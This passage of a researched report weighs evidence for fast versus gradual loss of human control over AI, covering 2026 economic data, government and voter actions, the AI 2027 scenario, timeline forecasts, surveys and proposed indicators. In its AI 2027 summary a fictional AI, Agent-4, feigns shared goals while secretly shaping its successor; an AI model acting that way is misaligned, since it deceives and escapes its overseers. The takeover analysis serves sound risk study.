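His case for AI in particular is weaker. He calls technology a leading contender to explain the rapid fall over the five quarters before he wrote, but his argument about that period relies on what AI could soon do. Profits have also grown quickly in industries that have little to do with AI. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, reports that between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose 590% in fossil fuels, 303% in computers and electronics, and 292% in chemicals (mostly drugs). The whole economy grew 53.5% over that period, before adjusting for inflation.

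AI could also lower the labour share without replacing workers. When companies spend heavily on data centres, much of the money becomes profit for chipmakers and other suppliers with few employees relative to their sales. In November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, though he saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, especially that of younger and less experienced people (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

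Whatever the cause, workers' pay now buys a smaller share of what the economy produces, so firms have somewhat less reason to produce what workers want. The change is still small compared with the collapse that the gradual account predicts. The share that workers lost has gone to shareholders and other owners, who are people, so this shift is evidence that economic influence has become more concentrated, not that it has passed to AI.

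### Why productivity is not yet a clear sign

If AI were doing a large part of the economy's work, output per hour of human work should rise quickly. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth of 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, which it revised to 2.4% on 8 December. Both figures are close to the average of 2.2% a year since 1947, though higher than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

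*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a CSIS analysis by Philip Luck, attributes much of the recent rise in US productivity to the aftermath of the pandemic. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. As they later let that surplus shrink, working hours grew more slowly while output kept growing at about its old pace, so output per hour rose without any new technology.

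Luck tested this explanation against the AI explanation by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers saw the largest slowdown in hours. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million Claude conversations, predicted which industries would cut back on labour or speed up productivity growth. Tighter immigration may have contributed too. The Nightly points out that it removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and so raised average output per hour among the remaining workers.

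The industry data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work, so Luck's comparison can't settle what happened in 2026. He also argues that a real technology boom should make output itself grow faster, as it did in the late 1990s. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours worked did not change. That looks more like such a boom than the preceding years did, but one quarter is too little to establish a trend. In February, the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* (2026) said that most studies of the whole economy had found limited evidence of an AI effect, and added that it might be too soon to see one.

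Modest productivity growth is evidence that AI had not taken over much of the economy's work by late 2026. Faster growth would not prove that people had lost influence, since tractors and electricity raised output without reducing human control.

### How a scientific conference responded to a flood of papers

Scientific conferences influence which results researchers notice and, indirectly, who gets hired. STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. The public list for the 2027 edition, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665 in November 2026.

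In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's programme committee blames AI for making it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Anyone who wanted to produce a plausible proof used to have to spend weeks learning the subject, which was a hidden safeguard for peer review. Nobody designed that safeguard, and it disappeared much as Kulveit and colleagues expect human guards and engineers to disappear as checks on their employers.

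The committee responded with experimental rules that limit each person to five papers, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. *How Will We Judge?* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a proposal from a separate group of theory faculty for universities to adapt as well. Hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and would test how well the candidate understands them.

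These rules are meant to protect human understanding directly, without treating a finished paper as proof of it. They may not be enough, because an author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote. Submissions also doubled despite the limit of five, although the conference might have received even more without it. With twice as many papers, reviewers have half as much time for each unless the conference recruits more of them. Reviewers may use AI too, which could save time but would also shift part of the judgement to AI.

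It is harder to decide whether a conference should accept a correct and important proof that no person understands. Accepting it would advance the subject, while rejecting it would keep the conference a place where people explain ideas to one another. Theoretical computer scientists had not previously had to make such a choice because of AI, and in 2026 people still made the decision.

### Governments that use AI and governments that restrain it

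Weather forecasting is a well-documented case of a government relying on AI for consequential decisions. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, though human forecasters still decide what to publish. On average, three-day forecasts from one of these models, made by Google DeepMind, are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

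Forecasters' judgement does not always help. The meteorologist Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), found that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September, by up to 30% at five days. A forecaster who overruled the model less often might therefore have been more accurate, in which case a falling override rate would be a sign of learning. Forecasting is unusually safe to delegate because forecasters can check predictions against the storm's actual path within days. A refused visa or benefit claim has no such check, and the person affected may be the only one who knows that the decision was wrong.

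Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. This matters less than using AI in decisions about claimants, since a member can read a speech before giving it and still chooses how to vote.

The US government has also shown that it can force a company to withdraw powerful AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. An executive order in June had called only for a "voluntary framework" for early government access to top models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

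The withdrawal is strong evidence that a state could still overrule a leading AI company in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the influence of citizens. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on how the framework worked. People outside the government can hardly contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

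Companies have also tried to restrain governments. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Another federal court, in California, had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

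In the gradual account, rulers gain freedom when they no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. In this case, an AI supplier tried to set its own limits, and the government treated the supplier's influence over its models as a security risk. Judges could still rule on the dispute and disagree about it. But if the government's position prevails, AI companies' ability to refuse will be a weak substitute for that of the people AI replaces.

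### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Reuters describes the midterm elections as having swung partly on a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI.

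Voters in these towns had influence that did not depend on their work. AI needs land, water and electricity, so residents can refuse a data centre even if no company would ever employ them. The account of gradual erosion includes little about this source of power. The power to refuse lasts as long as local votes are binding, and a state or national government that wants AI revenue could change the law.

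The votes are weaker evidence of a wish to keep control over AI. Opponents mainly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and many might accept a data centre that avoided these problems. A company that loses in one town can try another. Forty-one measures can slow construction and raise its cost without reducing AI use.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much people should eventually delegate to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping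 people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

Newsweek reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

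Nobody in the dispute openly defended giving up human control, which suggests that AI companies think that position is unpopular. Their statements are poor evidence of what they will do, because each company has commercial reasons to sound more trustworthy than its rivals.

Amodei's distinction works well for driving but less well inside an institution. Suppose a transport ministry asks AI to predict accidents, draft rules for self-driving cars, summarise the public's objections and rank the options. Each of these is a task, and the minister still signs the result, but may have chosen almost nothing in it. The gradual account describes how such tasks accumulate, which a promise never to let AI govern would not prevent.

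A few days later, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such a limit could slow a sudden intelligence explosion, but it would not stop a ministry from handing over its work to AI that is no smarter than its staff.

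### Erosion against resistance

By late 2026, the evidence that people could resist AI was stronger than the evidence that AI had already taken much influence from them. Voters blocked buildings, a government withdrew products, and a conference rewrote its rules within a year or so of the problem becoming serious. The signs of erosion were either small, like the loss of skill in the fraction experiment, or had several other plausible causes, like the fall in the labour share. As Jedlička expected, conflict began before AI had displaced many workers.

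The comparison favours resistance because resistance is easier to observe than erosion, regardless of which is stronger. A vote or a government order happens on a particular day and makes the news, but when many officials check AI's work a little less carefully each month, there is no single event to report. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from the United States, and one election season there may be a poor guide to other countries or later years.

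Resistance has worked mainly where a single decision could stop something. A vote can't decide how much people trust a chatbot with their relationships, or how many junior jobs a firm leaves unfilled. None of these victories required an institution to give up AI it already depended on. The 19 days without Anthropic's newest models came closest, but customers could still use its older models or its competitors' models.

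## Scenarios, simulations and expert forecasts

To estimate how either pathway might unfold, people write scenarios, run simulations and survey experts.

A scenario describes one possible future in detail. It lets readers check whether the events fit together and, if it gives dates, whether they happened when predicted. But every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening as described, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. A simulation turns assumptions into equations and runs them many times with different numbers. This can show which assumptions most affect the results, but not the effect of anything the equations leave out. A survey shows what a particular group believed when they answered, and the results can depend heavily on who was in the group and how the question was worded.

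### AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario of the fast pathway, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, the company uses its AI, Agent-1, to speed up its work on better algorithms by 50%, so a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. Late that year, a cheaper version of Agent-1 begins to take some jobs.

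In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research in 2027, and China steals the model. By the middle of the year, AI does most of the company's research, at about ten times the normal pace. OpenBrain then creates Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 pretends to share its makers' goals while secretly preparing to shape its successor. By the end of the year, AI far exceeds human ability.

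OpenBrain has most of the hardware it needs before this explosion begins. In late 2025 it is building data centres that could train a model with 10^28 operations, 500 times as many as GPT-4 required. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and puts almost half of it into one national project. The explosion takes less than a year, too little time to build chip factories, so it has to come from running better software on chips that companies already have or have ordered. It is closest to Forethought's rapid scenario but lacks the later stage in which AI speeds up chip production.

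The scenario also contains a compressed version of institutional erosion. As AI systems take over OpenBrain's work, fewer and fewer people manage them, and those people matter less. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that even if AI turns out to be aligned, power passes by default to between ten and a hundred technology executives and members of the US executive branch.

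Alexander also writes that the scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 before publication, and his co-authors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The authors thought the events of 2027 might plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

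### How its predictions have fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, scored the scenario's first year.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
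| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Already substantial | Behind |

Overall, they estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. These averages include revenue and valuations as well as AI's contribution to research, which matters much more for an intelligence explosion.

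The grade also depends on which prediction is used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew almost exactly as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' model at the time. But the graph they originally published contained an error, and progress was only 66% as fast as that graph predicted.

The AI 2027 team's assessment of the most important measure, how much AI speeds up research, changed during 2026. By November the team thought AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by more than the scenario had predicted for that date, putting the real acceleration about five months ahead of the scenario. The social predictions for late 2026 look less accurate. AI 2027 predicted turmoil in the job market for junior programmers, but the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr still saw relatively little displacement of workers overall. It also predicted that the Pentagon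 would be quietly contracting with the leading AI company, but the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic.

### The AI Futures model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, a simulation that forecasts three main milestones, and has since revised it several times. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that the company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

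The original version used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Small changes to these inputs had large effects on the forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this task length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to manage from three years of human work to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

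Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. They prefer the second. Its simplest form assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess over one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The wait is then

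5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The answer depends heavily on the current speed-up, which nobody has measured well.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
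| 4 times, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 5 months | September 2027 |

Requiring a speed-up of 32 times instead of 20 would delay the milestone by less than four months. Its date depends much more on how much AI helps programmers today, and estimates of that help differ by far more than the forecasts suggest.

The August version also simulated the time needed to train a new model before its software improvements could be used, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. This is the generation-time limit that Ord describes. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same equations but different assumptions, and their forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, with a 90% chance of one by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 90% chance by October 2070.

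### The November 2026 forecast

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance.

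They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the futures also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

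This implies a faster takeoff than some of the forecasters had expected. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about a year, and Lifland's was about two. By November, both thought AI might go from automating AI research to automating all white-collar work within months.

The new forecast is no more certain than its most important input, METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter. Lifland and colleagues also hadn't worked out why their model's predictions had been so far off, so they could not be sure that filtering its results had fixed the problem.

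Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly concluded from the same METR report that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He also reports that Christiano, who had popularised the gradual story seven years earlier, now saw a risk of AI takeover within six to twelve months and wanted AI companies to pause.

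In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli disagrees, pointing out that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether an excellent AI researcher would soon master everything else. Skills in other fields may require data that AI companies can't collect quickly. This matters for the fast pathway because an AI that could only do AI research might not be able to take control of anything.

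Tadepalli next objects that some of the acceleration METR found may come from extra hardware, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In a model he cites, doubling experimental compute relative to its past trend speeds up overall progress 1.24-fold. If the effects of AI and extra compute multiply, AI would still account for a 1.6-fold speed-up out of METR's central estimate of two. Experimental compute would have to be about three times its trend level to explain half of the acceleration. More hardware therefore probably weakens the case for an explosion driven by AI researchers less than Tadepalli suggests, unless the increase was very large.

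He also doubts Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them, which reached 12-fold in October. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. OpenAI's researchers gave much lower answers. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This comparison leaves out the help that researchers already get from GPT-5.2.

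### How little one delayed training run might change

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model used for this estimate slightly understated the effect. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so most of the work towards better AI did not stop.

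Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. If this rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, Lifland estimates that it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout takeoff.

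*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the best model already available, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

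Taking hardware away from research would have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting AI capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. In their illustrative disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the limit would cut its research hardware by about three-quarters. If they are right, AI researchers cannot easily replace compute, and a government that controlled how companies used their chips could slow the fast pathway considerably.

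### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this whole picture. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. "Normal" technologies can transform society, but they do so through people and institutions that decide how to use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* after many readers misunderstood it. They argue that better AI has no large effect on society until someone deploys it, and that people can intervene at each of the many steps between a laboratory and a hospital, court or factory. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They therefore reject the idea of a fast takeoff and recommend making society resilient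 to harms that nobody can predict.

Slow adoption would weaken the case for the fast pathway only if an intelligence explosion depended on wide adoption. AI companies can use a new model for research long before hospitals use it, and their researchers are among the fastest adopters of AI. Narayanan addressed this point in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI had automated. He argued that automating tasks differs from automating the whole research process, and that even a fully automated process might not speed up progress. In software companies where AI writes nearly all the code, people still do the work that is hard to specify, and products have not clearly improved. He expects the same human bottleneck to remain in AI research.

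METR's estimate, published several weeks later, is evidence against part of this argument because it suggests that automation had already sped up progress at one company, but it does not show that the human bottleneck will disappear. Narayanan's prediction would fail if an AI company removed people from the remaining work and progress kept accelerating.

He regards this bottleneck as essential for human control. People don't have to approve every task as long as they can intervene at enough points and understand what the AI is doing. He thinks control could break down if AI systems began building their successors without people, and he considers that process a better target for regulation than the amount of compute used.

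"AI as normal technology" is a stronger argument against a fast takeoff than against gradual disempowerment. If AI spreads over decades, people have time to adapt, but the gradual account also assumes that AI spreads through firms and governments over time. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep their ability to intervene and advise investing in it, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove people from the positions where they could intervene. "AI as normal technology" also does not try to predict what would happen beyond a world with much more advanced AI, so it gives little reason to rule out a later loss of control.

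Forecasts about society may be the hardest to make. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 might look like. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its technical predictions proved remarkably accurate, but that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo later accepted. The gradual account is mainly a forecast of social effects, and it contains few dated predictions that could be graded as strictly as those in AI 2027.

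### What the surveys ask

The largest survey here polled 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

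The audience of an event at Harvard University answered a similar question for that paper. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to a change in wording and two more years of AI progress. Neither group was asked how people would lose control, so someone who feared a robot army and someone who feared a slow loss of influence could both have answered 20%.

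*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading people in AI companies and universities. Many considered the automation of AI research the field's most urgent risk, but they disagreed about whether and when it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Interviews can reveal people's reasons, but a chosen sample of 25 experts cannot show what the whole field believes. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI ever faster, resulting in "exponential growth" in capabilities. Exponential growth can continue at a constant percentage rate, so two experts could agree that an "explosion" is likely while expecting very different futures.

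*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This shows concern about the pace of progress, but respondents could have supported a slowdown because they feared either pathway.

Experts have recently been too cautious about AI's technical progress. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. People with strong records of predicting world events underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months. This is a reason to take fast timelines seriously, but predicting test scores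 correctly for 18 months does not make someone a good judge of whether people will lose control.

None of these survey results gives separate probabilities for the two pathways. Asking for them would be difficult because one pathway could lead to the other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that an explosion could threaten human control of AI and severely weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. A useful survey would have to ask what first caused the loss of control, how long it took and whether any AI system had sought power.

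## Which observations would tell the pathways apart

An observation helps tell the two pathways apart only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Better test scores, wider use of AI and record chip sales fit both, so they help very little. Most observations that would help more are harder to make.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Under the fast hypothesis, people lose control through an intelligence explosion. Under the gradual hypothesis, they lose it through institutional erosion while AI improves at roughly its past pace. Neither may happen, and people may stay able to overrule AI systems and the institutions that use them. The table lists what we could expect to see under each hypothesis in the years before any loss of control.

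| Observation | Fast explosion | Gradual erosion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of AI chip output | Shortens repeatedly once AI speeds up production; may not change if software alone drives the explosion | Roughly steady, with booms and slumps | Steady or lengthening |
| Time to design chips and build factories | Falls from years to months if chips drive the explosion | Falls slowly | Little change |
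| Progress per unit of compute | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Close to its past rate | Past rate or slower |
| Gap between laboratories' internal and public models | Widens | Small, because institutions can depend only on AI they can use | Small |
| Public decisions that nobody reviews | Few beforehand; possibly a sudden rise later | Rise for years in many agencies | Rise only where audits and appeals work |
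| States' reliance on AI revenue | Low beforehand | Rises as taxes on wages shrink | May rise, but other taxes stay large |
| Success in reversing delegation | High until shortly before control is lost | Falls year by year | Stays high, or recovers after failures |

Chip output can double faster because companies spend more and build several factories at once, even if each factory takes as long to build as before. In the 2023 boom, output was doubling in under five months, and the doubling time later lengthened to nine. If AI were speeding up chipmaking, design and construction times should also fall. Ord emphasises these generation times, and chip production cannot approach a vertical asymptote unless they keep shrinking.

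*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. One is progress per unit of compute, measured by how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* models how this measure might behave once AI does all the research, starting from an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months. If returns to research match the average across three fields of AI, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the first four take roughly 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. On the gradual hypothesis, doublings would keep taking about 4.5 months. An explosion on existing chips should therefore show up in this measure well before it affects chip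 production.

The gap between internal and public models matters because a company that expects an intelligence explosion may gain more from using its best model for research than from selling access to it. Two of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named the decision to keep models internal as a key milestone. But a company might also hold a model back to finish safety tests, or because a government ordered it to, as happened in June 2026. Knowing how much compute the company uses to run the model on its own research would help show which explanation is right.

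A public decision counts as reviewed only if a person had the time and authority to change the outcome. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies keep a list of the actions their systems may take without human approval. Ministries could keep the same kind of list, and auditors could compare it from year to year.

Trying to reverse delegation is the most direct test of the gradual hypothesis. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that delegation is compatible with human control as long as people keep effective decision rights and have a replacement for the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A good drill would test all of these. For example, a tax office might process returns for a week without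 its usual AI system, then find out whether it could legally and affordably change supplier.

Jedlička expects AI's path through society to branch and sometimes reverse, which the gradual accounts mostly leave out. If an agency restored human review after a scandal and kept it for ten years while neighbouring agencies automated, that would be evidence that neither pathway is correct. A six-month reversal would not be, because the gradual account also predicts that people will try to take back control and fail.

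### Proposed thresholds

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measurements of how much AI contributes to their research, but neither has proposed levels at which these would trigger limits. The thresholds in the next table are proposals that no company or government has adopted, and they should change as better data becomes available.

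| Observation | Proposed threshold | Hypothesis it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of AI chip output | Three successive cuts of at least a quarter each | Fast |
| Time to build factories | New chip factories in two countries reach volume production within a year of groundbreaking | Fast |
| Progress per unit of compute | Efficiency doubles in two months or less, twice in a row | Fast |
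| Internal–public gap | Internal models are a year of public progress ahead, and the lead has grown in three successive assessments | Fast |
| Unreviewed public decisions | Most decisions on benefits, visas and policing in most large agencies, after five years of increases | Gradual |
| States' reliance on AI revenue | 30% of government revenue, about Norway's share from oil | Gradual |
| Reversing delegation | Fewer than half of unannounced drills restore the service on time | Gradual |

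Several of these thresholds require a change to happen more than once, because AI progress has sped up before without exploding. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models began improving 90% faster on its capabilities index in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a shift towards reinforcement learning. A new method can cause a single lasting increase in pace, whereas in an explosion each increase would help cause the next.

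More automation of research is not enough to tell the pathways apart either. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an Anthropic report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that companies may need increasing automation just to maintain the existing pace of progress, for example if ideas are getting harder to find. The proposed thresholds for the fast pathway therefore mostly concern results, such as efficiency and chip output, rather than AI's share of the work.

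### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true ÷ probability if the second is true

Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose someone gives the fast and gradual hypotheses even odds, then sees labour's share of income fall. They think this had a probability of 0.7 under the fast hypothesis, since an investment boom sends a lot of income to chipmakers, and 0.8 under the gradual one. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875, so the odds barely change.

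They then learn that the doubling time of chip output has fallen three times in a row. They give this a probability of only 0.4 under the fast hypothesis, because an explosion might run on existing chips. They give it 0.05 under the gradual hypothesis, because that hypothesis doesn't require chip production to keep accelerating. The ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.05 = 8.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds, fast to gradual | Probability of fast |
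|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Labour share falls | 0.875 | 7 to 8 | 47% |
| Three cuts in doubling time | 8 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Both | 7 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| No such series of cuts | 0.63 | 0.63 to 1 | 39% |

The last row is (1 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.05). Seeing the cuts would be strong evidence for a fast explosion, but not seeing them is only weak evidence against one, so someone who watched only chip factories and saw no cuts would have little reason to feel safe.

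These probabilities are illustrative, and the result depends most on the smallest one. If ordinary investment booms could easily produce three cuts in a row, the probability of seeing them under the gradual hypothesis might be 0.2. The ratio would then fall from 8 to 2, and the combined odds from 7:1 to 1.75:1. People who disagree about the pathways could therefore make progress by estimating how often chip output would accelerate repeatedly without AI designing the chips or building the factories.

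Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that, within each hypothesis, one observation does not make the other more likely. This isn't quite true, because a chip boom can lower the labour share. The error is probably small here, since the labour share hardly affects the odds. It would be serious if someone counted chip output and chip sales as separate evidence and multiplied 8 by 8, because the two measure nearly the same thing.

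The example leaves out the possibility that neither pathway happens. Suppose all three hypotheses start at one third, and that if neither pathway happens, the labour share has a 0.6 probability of falling and the three cuts have a 0.05 probability of happening. After both observations, the fast hypothesis is at 80%, the gradual one at 11%, and "neither" at 9%. The odds between fast and gradual are still 7 to 1. The falling labour share alone would put the gradual hypothesis at 38% and lower "neither" only from 33% to 29%, so it is poor evidence that people are losing control.

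### Why some signs arrive too late

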